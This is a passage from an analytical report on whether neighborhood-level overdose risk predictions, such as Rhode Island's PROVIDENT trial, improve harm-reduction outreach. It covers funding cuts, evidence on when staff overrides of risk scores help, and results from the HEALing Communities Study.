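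*Transforming data for harm reduction progress* (Marshall, Yedinak and colleagues, 2023) lists limited organizational capacity among PROVIDENT's main challenges, along with ethical concerns about moving urgently needed resources because of a prediction. If a team has no spare hours, visiting a newly highlighted neighborhood means seeing less of its current clients. The team gives up relationships that took months to build and starts work in a place where nobody knows its staff yet.

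The Indiana review teams had similar problems with a dashboard that made no predictions. One team member told Salvi and colleagues that the team had written a plan for using the dashboard, but the person responsible for it left. A nurse said that people were worn out after funding cuts and that the dashboard was sometimes "just one more thing." A police social worker could think of ten programs in response to the data, but had no money for them. Salvi and colleagues suggest giving each team a data specialist, who could save the others time but might also need a salary.

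Much of the money for this work is federal. The CDC's Overdose Data to Action program provides more than $300 million a year to 90 state, tribal, local and territorial health departments, according to Gallego (2025), a US senator who wrote to the agency about delays. In July 2025 the Trump administration was holding back $140 million of this, and many grants were due to end by September 1. A CDC employee quoted in OPB's *White House says U.S. fentanyl overdose programs will be funded "in increments"* (2025) said that a health department can spend only the money it has in the bank. In August, a senior CDC official told reporters that the full amount would arrive, according to NPR's *CDC to disburse delayed funds for fighting fentanyl and more, staffers say* (2025).

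Even a delay in funding makes predictions harder to use. A department that has received half its grant and doesn't know when the rest will come can hardly hire an outreach worker for the six months that a Rhode Island forecast covers.

Other federal money has come with new restrictions. In April 2026 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which funds much of the country's addiction treatment and prevention, told health departments they could no longer use its grants for drug test strips, saying that harm reduction efforts "facilitate illicit drug use." WVXU's *Ohio orgs to distribute fewer fentanyl test strips amid federal funding rollback* (2026) reports that Ohio's state program then stopped supplying strips to community groups. The health department in Columbus had received more than 50,000 strips in two years. It told WOSU, for *Federal funding ends for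 fentanyl test strips* (2026), that it would have to replace them from budgets that were already tight.

Federal officials say they will keep expanding access to naloxone, so a department can still send it to a high-risk neighborhood. But if the danger there is fentanyl in the cocaine supply, test strips would let people detect it before using the cocaine, and the department may now have none to send.

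Harm reduction organizations like those in Rhode Island are especially exposed to political pressure on their funding. Talking Points Memo's *'Ugly Language' and Nervous Funders* describes funders who feared what might come next and told programs to stop activities that the president's executive orders do not forbid. In January 2026 the administration canceled $2 billion in addiction and mental health grants, then restored them after members of both parties objected.

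The administration proposed eliminating SAMHSA and the CDC's injury center in the 2026 budget, but Congress funded both, according to Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *The FY 2027 President's Budget Request* (2026). For 2027, the administration requested $588 million for injury prevention programs, according to NACCHO, the national association of local health departments. That would cut their funding by $173 million, or almost a quarter.

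Less money would also weaken the case for a complicated model, because it has less of an advantage over a simple ranking when organizations can cover only a few neighborhoods. They might do better to spend the money on outreach instead of the model.

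## Are decisions better when staff depart from a score?

No study appears to have measured whether overriding a risk score improves decisions about where to focus overdose prevention. The Rhode Island click data don't show where teams went, and *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* covers what staff thought of the forecasts but not how many overdoses followed in the places they chose instead. The closest evidence comes from restaurant inspections, child protection and other services where researchers could compare people's choices with a model's.

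### When an override should help, and when it can hurt

Overriding a score should help when staff know something that is true, affects overdose risk and is missing from the model's data. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same score, and an outreach worker hears that a motel in one of them has taken in people from a camp that police cleared last week. The model's data may not show the move for months, so the worker has a good reason to put that neighborhood first. If the rumor is false, or the people have since moved on, the override wastes a shift.

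People can have useful information and still predict worse than a model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a mathematical example, which a simpler one can illustrate. Suppose the overdoses in an area depend on its history, which the model measures exactly, and on recent changes, which only the worker sees. The worker starts from a guess of 5, adds or subtracts 1 depending on whether the area has a bad history, and does the same for recent news:

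| Area | History | Recent change | Actual overdoses | Model's estimate | Worker's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model is off by 1 in every area, and the worker is off by 2. But the model gives A and B the same score, while the worker correctly puts A first. However, the worker rates B and C equally, although B has more than twice as many overdoses. A department would do best to start from the score and let the worker make small adjustments.

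Overriding a score can make a decision worse when the reason for the override is already in the data. If a worker moves a neighborhood up the list because they remember four ambulance calls there last spring, they count those calls twice, since the calls already raised the neighborhood's score. Habit can cause a similar error when a team keeps going to a corner that was dangerous three years ago.

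A recent death can also influence a worker too much, especially if the worker knew the person. Deaths occur by chance in many neighborhoods, so if a Rhode Island team added every neighborhood with a death in the past six months, its list would grow from 162 to about 265. A death is a better reason to override the score if it reveals a danger to other people, such as fentanyl in the local cocaine.

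### Restaurant inspectors who skipped better picks

The closest study of overrides that choose among places took place in a large US city from February to March 2016. The city had 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors, who were supposed to visit every establishment twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a working draft, compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect:

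- inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them
- a simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations
- a random forest used past violations and data from the review site Yelp

The city mixed the top picks from all three in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list. It told them some picks came from data but did not mention an algorithm. Inspectors still skipped many restaurants, and they skipped the algorithms' picks more often than their own.

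The table covers restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20. A minor violation counts as one point and the most serious kind as five.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | About 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | About 11.8 |

The simple average did almost as well as the random forest, but the study was too small to rule out a sizable difference.

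Inspectors most often said they departed from the lists because the lists ignored travel distance. But a restaurant picked by an algorithm was often closer than the one they visited next. The restaurants they preferred were not clearly more overdue for inspection, more popular or more prone to serious violations. They tended to be older businesses, and people involved in the pilot said inspectors associated age with violations. This looks like the harmful kind of override, in which people replace a record of past violations with a rule of thumb.

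Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. If inspectors had skipped the cleanest of the algorithms' picks, the violations in the table would exaggerate the algorithms' advantage. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favored the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but this doesn't rule out the problem. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), is slightly more favorable to the inspectors. It concludes that they overrode the algorithms partly to serve other goals, but that this didn't substantially improve results on those goals overall.

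City departments still value this discretion. In interviews for the draft, one manager pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches. That is a good reason to override an algorithm that doesn't include the baseball schedule. But the schedule is public, so the city could add it to the algorithm. If inspectors then kept making their own adjustment, they would be counting the effect of the season twice.

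Outreach workers may do better than these inspectors. The city moved inspectors to a new area every two years, while an outreach worker may have known the same streets for a decade. Drug markets also move more easily than restaurants, so past records may be less useful for predicting overdoses. But outreach workers may find it hard to improve with experience, because they may never learn how many people overdosed in a neighborhood their team skipped, whereas an inspector finds out the same day whether a restaurant has violations.

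### Child welfare workers who corrected wrong scores

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a faulty score. In August 2016, the county began giving hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. Staff used it, along with the call and the family's records, to decide whether to investigate. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

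A technical fault then set some of the inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw through December 2017 with the correct scores. Staff had not ignored the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but a larger share of the investigations went to high-risk cases than before.

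Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Social workers visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. The staff had apparently noticed that some families were in more danger than the displayed score suggested.

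Staff were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. The clearest sign that they corrected such scores was in cases marked for near-automatic investigation. They investigated 66% of all these cases, and 57% of those marked in error.

The study shows that people can catch errors in a model's data. It is weaker evidence that they can improve on a score that works properly, because staff could look up the correct records, which the model should have had. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so newer staff might not have caught as many errors. Health departments could face a similar fault if one town's ambulance data stopped arriving and the model treated the gap as a sudden end to overdoses, though an outreach worker there would probably notice that overdoses were continuing.

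People don't always intervene where it would help most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors to see how the Allegheny staff decided when to trust the score. Staff considered what they knew about a family beyond the data and how reliable they thought the score was compared with their own judgment. They also felt pressure from the agency about how to use the score. And they knew that they had to decide whether a child needed an investigation now, while the score predicted something else.

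GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who objected that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The prison record was already in the data, so the worker was not adding a new fact. If old prison terms help predict whether a child will later be removed from home, ignoring them makes that prediction worse. But the worker may be right that such a record is a poor reason to investigate a family now.

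The Allegheny workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, according to GroupLens. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research in which judges' discretion instead increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. A health department that allows overrides should therefore check whether the overrides move outreach toward or away from neighborhoods where fewer residents are White.

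The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial in another county's child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether teams could see a risk score for each reported family. Teams of about five people discussed the reports and could use the score or ignore it. They looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

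Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate more children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that having the score helped them focus on other information, such as recent changes in a family. They may also have chosen the families an investigation would help most, who are not necessarily those at highest risk.

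The trial compared teams that had a score with teams that had none. It could not test whether teams should have been free to override the score, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done, and concluded that people with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. That conclusion depends on their assumptions, unlike the fall in injuries, which is an experimental result.

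Child protection teams also get new information with every case, because each one begins with a report about a particular family. Health departments don't receive a similar report for each of 162 neighborhoods. They could still copy the morning meeting and have several people discuss a proposed override before moving a van.

### Who does better alone

Whether overrides help may depend on whether the staff or the model would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The paper reports differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026),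 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but when the AI was better, people who could override it lost part of its advantage (−0.54).

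One research group in the 2024 analysis tested this by using the same setup on different tasks. People sorting bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was again right 73% of the time by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

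Nobody has compared overdose outreach decisions that follow a score with those that depart from it. Overrides will probably improve decisions if experienced workers choose neighborhoods better than the model does, and will probably make them worse if the model chooses better. Even then, staff may do better with the score than they did before they had it.

These averages are a rough guide at best, because results varied widely between experiments. Many experiments used online workers, who had no local knowledge to add. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models such as overdose risk scores. AI agents did its searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. The analysis shows that the pattern also occurs with newer AI, but it provides little evidence about how outreach workers would use a ranking.

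The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments may explain this. In outreach, a model can rank neighborhoods, and staff can choose the street, the hour and the parking space. Smith and colleagues report that a clinic team in Houston's Magnolia Park planned to move its van within the neighborhood because a location there was on the fire department's overdose surveillance list. A move like that uses local information without overriding a neighborhood ranking.

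### Testing whether staff add information

Alur and colleagues developed a test of whether experts use information that a model's inputs leave out. It works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to exchange the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled predictions, and repeat many times.
4. Compare these counts with the errors in the expert's real predictions.

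If the experts know nothing beyond the inputs, swapping their predictions within a pair should not change the number of errors on average. If their real predictions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, they are probably using other information.

The researchers applied the test to doctors' decisions to admit or send home 3,617 emergency room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score based on nine facts about each patient did about as well as the doctors, or better. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, compared with 99% for the doctors.

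But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. If the doctors had known nothing extra, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly. They evidently knew something not included in the nine facts, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

A health department could pair neighborhoods with similar scores and ask staff which one in each pair will have more overdoses. Suppose the counts later differ in 30 pairs and staff were right about 21. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. To get 30 pairs that differ, the department would need to start with around 54, because about 45% of pairs would have the same number of deaths in six months if deaths matched the average for Rhode Island's prioritized neighborhoods.

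Passing the test would not prove that overrides improve decisions. Staff might know something useful and give it too much weight, like the worker who rated areas B and C equally. Alur and colleagues also warn that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome, and outreach is meant to change it.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Discretion in the Loop* when they applied the test to academic advisors at Georgia State University. They estimated that about two-thirds of the advisors' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that advisors had used information outside the data to choose whom to help. But they proved that observational data alone can't establish that advisors did this. If students who got extra help did well, the advisors may have picked the right students, or the help may have worked for any student.

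### A log of overrides

A department could start its own evaluation with a spreadsheet. Before each round of outreach, it would record three lists: the model's, one that staff made without seeing the model's, and the final list that staff chose after seeing the model's. It would then compare each list with later overdoses to see whether the final list was better than the other two.

Suppose the model picks 30 areas, and staff drop six of them and add six others. Over the next six months, the dropped areas have three fatal overdoses and the added ones have five. The other 24 areas are on both lists, so they don't affect the comparison. The staff's list therefore included two more fatal overdoses than the model's.

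The log should also include the reason for each change:

| Change | Reason | Areas | Fatal overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | New report about the drug supply | 2 | 3 |
| Added | Clients had moved there | 2 | 1 |
| Added | The team has always gone there | 2 | 1 |
| Dropped | Staff thought the problem had moved away | 3 | 1 |
| Dropped | No local contacts | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped | Recent shootings | 1 | 2 |

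The area with the shootings had two deaths, but staff dropped it to protect the team, so that decision should not count against their judgment of overdose risk. Over many rounds, the log might show that reports about the drug supply are a good reason to override the model and that habit is a bad one.

Outreach distorts the comparison because the team visits the areas it added but not the ones it dropped. Suppose the dropped areas had three deaths, and the added areas would have had six without outreach, but naloxone prevented half of them. The log would show three deaths in each group and no benefit from the swap, even though staff had correctly picked the more dangerous areas. Counting nonfatal overdoses could distort the comparison the other way if outreach workers persuade more people to call 911.

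The effect on deaths may be small. In a simulation of Rhode Island from *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies*, 10,000 extra naloxone kits aimed at people who inject drugs prevented an average of 45.5 of 756 expected opioid overdose deaths over three years, or 6%. Intensive work in six neighborhoods might do more. Even a small distortion matters in a long evaluation, because it favors the same side in every round, while random differences tend to even out.

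The department could remove most of the distortion by choosing at random among the 12 disputed areas, sending outreach to three of the six that staff added and three of the six that they dropped. Both groups would then get similar amounts of outreach, so a difference in deaths would be better evidence of whether staff or the score was more accurate about risk. Staff would have to give up half of their picks for that round, which they may find hard to accept. If they heard that fentanyl had turned up in cocaine in one of the areas, they should send outreach there regardless of the draw and exclude that area from the comparison.

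One round would still be very weak evidence. If the added and dropped areas were equally dangerous, each of the eight deaths would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the added areas would have five or more of them about 36% of the time by chance.

Suppose the areas staff pick have five deaths for every three in the areas they drop. The department would need to record about 100 deaths in the swapped areas to have an 80% chance of getting a result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. At eight deaths per round, that would take more than six years, and both the model and the staff would probably have changed by then. Six departments of the same size could record that many deaths in about a year if they kept the same kind of log. But the combined result would be an average, and one department's staff might be much better at choosing areas than another's.

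## Does targeting by prediction prevent overdoses?

An accurate list of high-risk neighborhoods saves lives only if it changes what happens there. The Rhode Island researchers tested this in the PROVIDENT trial by comparing overdoses in towns where outreach staff and the state could see the model's predictions with those in towns where they could not.

### The PROVIDENT trial

From November 2021 to August 2024, the health department and its partners received the list of prioritized neighborhoods for a randomly chosen half of the state's 39 cities and towns, and were supposed to direct services there. Brown University's registry entry, *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment (PROVIDENT)* (2021), lists four kinds of planned service: education for doctors about risky prescribing, wider access to buprenorphine and methadone, more naloxone, and street outreach by coaches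 who are in recovery.

The control towns were due to get the same services at their existing levels, along with the usual surveillance reports. The trial therefore tested whether adding predictions to the usual data helps the same services prevent more overdoses, not whether outreach is better than no outreach. No group of towns received a simple ranking by past deaths, so even a clear success would not show that a department needs machine learning.

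The modelers did not know which towns were in which group, and neither did the people who assessed the outcomes. Outreach staff did know.

### A change in what counts as an overdose

The main outcome combines fatal and nonfatal overdoses, but the researchers changed how they count the nonfatal ones. In February 2023, fifteen months into the trial, their registry entry still defined these as emergency department visits for suspected overdoses, which hospitals report to the state within 48 hours. They are now defined as ambulance runs for suspected opioid overdoses. The researchers also replaced a rate for each municipality with cumulative incidence, the number of overdoses per 10,000 residents over the whole follow-up.

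The two sources include different people, because some reach the hospital in a friend's car and others refuse to get into the ambulance. The newer definition counts deaths from any drug, but it counts nonfatal overdoses only when they look like opioid overdoses, so it leaves out people who survive a methamphetamine overdose.

Researchers often have good reasons to change a data source during a long trial. The change is a problem if they make it after seeing which version gives the better result. Masking the assessors reduces that risk, but seeing the result under both definitions would still help.

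The newer entry gives the follow-up as 0.5 to 2.75 years after the start, apparently to give organizations six months to act on the first predictions. This is sensible, but it excludes the months when staff looked at the most highlighted neighborhoods.

Combining deaths with nonfatal overdoses gives the researchers many more events to compare, but it can hide the benefit of naloxone. Suppose a town would have 100 recorded overdoses, ten of them fatal. Outreach workers hand out more naloxone, and bystanders use it to save three of the ten people who would have died, calling 911 each time. Deaths fall by 30%, but the town still records 100 overdoses. If the bystanders had not called 911, it would have recorded 97. The combined count won't fall much unless people overdose less often or ambulance crews hear about fewer overdoses.

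### The results

The registry lists results as posted on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later Brandon Marshall, who led the trial, discussed the findings in a webinar for NDARC, an Australian drug research center. NDARC's webinar announcement, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), does not give the size or direction of the effect. The posting isn't evidence that the trial succeeded, because registries also publish disappointing results.

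A department reading the results should first look at the ratio of overdoses per resident between the two groups and the interval around it. It should then look for separate results on deaths, because of the problem with naloxone.

The answer should come from comparing towns that received predictions with the control towns, rather than from whether overdoses fell in the towns with predictions. Overdose deaths in Rhode Island have dropped by 50% since 2022, according to Providence Business News' *Overdose deaths in R.I. fall for third year in a row*. Part of that drop came during the trial, so almost any program running at the time would have looked good in a before-and-after comparison.

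### From a prediction to a prevented death

A prediction saves a life only if the model identifies a neighborhood where someone would otherwise die, staff look at the prediction, they send more outreach there than they would have anyway, and the outreach works for that person. The effects of these steps multiply, so a weakness at any step limits how many lives the predictions can save.

A rough calculation for Rhode Island is possible for the first two steps. In the validation periods, the prioritized neighborhoods contained 44% of deaths. When the click counts from Skinner and colleagues are added up over all five periods, staff clicked on 54% of the prioritized neighborhoods they could see were on the list and 32% of those whose status was hidden. The labels therefore drew attention to about 21% of the listed neighborhoods that staff would not otherwise have looked at. The last two percentages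 in this table are guesses:

| Step | Share | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected in towns with predictions | | 100 |
| In prioritized neighborhoods | 44% | 44 |
| Where staff looked because of the label | 21% | 9 |
| Where the team then did more outreach | 50% (guess) | 5 |
| That the extra outreach prevented | 20% (guess) | 1 |

Based on these figures, the predictions would prevent about one death in 100. The true effect could be larger, because state officials could send naloxone to a neighborhood without anyone clicking on it, and staff might spend more hours in a neighborhood they already visited if it was labeled. It could also be smaller, because teams with no spare hours have to take them from elsewhere.

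Even if every prioritized neighborhood received extra outreach that prevented a fifth of its deaths, total deaths would fall by only about 9%. That reduction would be well worth having, but a trial could easily fail to detect it.

If the result is null, it will be hard to say why. The model may have lost accuracy after the drug supply changed. Staff may have looked at the map but still gone to their usual places, or reached the right neighborhood without reaching the people who use drugs alone at home. Each of these problems would give a ratio of about 1, but each needs a different remedy, and a better model would fix only the first.

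The researchers can check the ranking against later deaths, but to check whether resources moved, they would need data on outreach hours and naloxone deliveries by neighborhood, including in the control towns. According to *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, the organizations had contracts to use the forecasts. So if predictions made little difference there, they would probably make even less in a department that only received a login.

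### How much the services can do

Naloxone works for the person who gets it in time, but it is less certain that handing out more of it lowers deaths across an area. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) describes a study that found naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses as US deaths fell after 2023. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, said that "we have to look to other causes for overdose declines."

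Naloxone could have saved many lives every year without explaining the fall, if bystanders and ambulance crews used it in the same share of overdoses each year. But the finding does suggest caution about expecting a large drop in deaths from moving kits around. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies* found in a Rhode Island simulation that the best strategy was to give extra kits to people who inject drugs according to geographic need. This supports targeting in principle, though getting kits to the right people is much harder in practice than in a simulation.

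Treatment can reduce overdoses as well as deaths, but it takes time. *The HEALing Communities Study* (Samet, 2025) cites research in which buprenorphine and methadone cut opioid overdoses by 59%, and in which 57% of people who started buprenorphine were still taking it four to six months later. If outreach workers persuaded ten of every 100 people at risk in a neighborhood to start buprenorphine, about six would still be taking it by then. If those six had a 59% lower risk, overdoses in the whole group would fall by about 3%.

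### What randomizing whole towns does to the estimate

Randomizing towns was a reasonable choice. Outreach workers and their clients constantly cross between neighborhoods, so the two groups would have been hard to keep apart in a trial that randomized neighborhoods. The trial also counted every overdose in a town, so its result includes any harm to neighborhoods off the list. If a team prevents two overdoses in a listed neighborhood but misses two elsewhere in town that it would otherwise have prevented, the trial correctly shows no gain.

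The cost is that 39 towns is a small number. One bad batch of fentanyl in a city can change the average for its whole group. Suppose towns' overdose rates typically differ by 25% for reasons that have nothing to do with predictions. With 20 towns in one group and 19 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

25% × √(1/20 + 1/19) ≈ 8%

The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the true difference were about 2.8 standard errors, or a little over 20%. If predictions reduced overdoses by 10%, a typical 95% interval would run from about 23% fewer overdoses to 5% more, and many readers would conclude that the predictions had failed. Adjusting for each town's earlier overdose rate would make the estimate more precise, because much of the difference between towns persists from year to year. A larger number of overdoses per town would not improve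 on these figures, since the calculation already leaves out chance variation within towns.

The groups also differed greatly in size. Counts from Skinner and colleagues imply that 499 of the 809 neighborhoods were in towns with predictions and 310 were in control towns. This does not bias the comparison of rates, but it shows how much depended on which group a few large cities were assigned to.

The same three harm reduction organizations used the dashboard during the trial, and their staff could work in both groups of towns, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The predictions would look less useful than they are if staff learned from the map that overdoses cluster around a certain kind of motel and used that knowledge in a control town, or if a client picked up naloxone in one town and used it in another.

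Moving outreach between towns would do the opposite. Suppose an organization shifts 100 hours from control towns to towns with predictions, and every 100 hours of outreach prevents two overdoses wherever in the state it takes place. The control towns would have two more overdoses and the towns with predictions two fewer, so the trial would find a difference of four even though Rhode Island had as many overdoses as before. The click data for the fourth period show no sign of such a shift, but clicks are a poor measure of where outreach workers spent their hours.

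### A larger trial without a risk score

The HEALing Communities Study shows how hard it is to reduce deaths even with much more money. It covered 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, most of them whole counties, and randomly assigned 34 to start immediately and 33 to wait. The 34 that started first received an average of $672,000 each in New York and as much as $1.72 million in Massachusetts.

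Local coalitions used community profiles and data dashboards, not a risk score, to choose from a menu of evidence-based measures. *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* explains that each coalition had to pick at least one measure from each of five categories, covering naloxone, safer prescribing and three aspects of treatment. Advisory boards included people who used drugs, relatives and harm reduction workers. This approach is close to what the Pennsylvania officials wanted.

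The researchers compared opioid overdose deaths among adults from July 2021 to June 2022:

| | Communities that started first | Communities that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid overdose deaths | 2,220 | 2,297 |
| Adjusted deaths per 100,000 adults | 47.2 | 51.7 |

The communities that started first had about 9% fewer deaths than expected (adjusted rate ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.09), but the data are compatible with anything from a 24% reduction to a 9% increase. The study was designed to detect a 40% reduction, which the interval rules out, and it had an 83% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. If the true effect was a 9% reduction, the program prevented around 200 deaths in a year, but the study was too small to prove it.

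Samet reports that communities with coalitions distributed 79% more naloxone than those that waited, almost entirely because community programs gave out about twice as much. So naloxone distribution can increase substantially without a clear fall in deaths.

Timing was part of the problem. The coalitions chose 806 strategies and implemented 615 by the end of the comparison year, but only 235 of those had begun when the year started. A strategy counted as implemented once it had delivered a single service. The COVID-19 pandemic also took up health workers' time, fentanyl was spreading into stimulants, and communities on the waiting list could get pandemic-era money for similar work.

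A later analysis was more encouraging. *HEALing Communities Study Finds 15% Decrease in Non-Fatal Opioid Overdose* (Barrows, 2025) reports 15% fewer nonfatal opioid overdoses in the communities that started first. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, but nonfatal overdoses were one of several secondary outcomes, and the study counted them from emergency department visits and hospital stays. Naloxone had become much more available, so friends may have revived some people who never went to the hospital, and the study would have missed those overdoses.

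The results for single states suggest how precise Rhode Island's estimate might be. In Massachusetts, with 16 communities and 442 deaths, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.37. PROVIDENT has more towns and a longer follow-up, and it also counts nonfatal overdoses, so its estimate should be more precise, but it still covers only one small state.

The study can't show whether predictions work, because every community that started first got the whole package. Supporters of prediction can argue that the coalitions had plenty of naloxone but no forecast of which neighborhoods needed it most. Skeptics can reply that the coalitions had data, money and local advice, so a ranking would have added little. A trial could settle this by giving all its towns the same extra naloxone and outreach hours, and randomizing only whether a model or local staff chose the neighborhoods.
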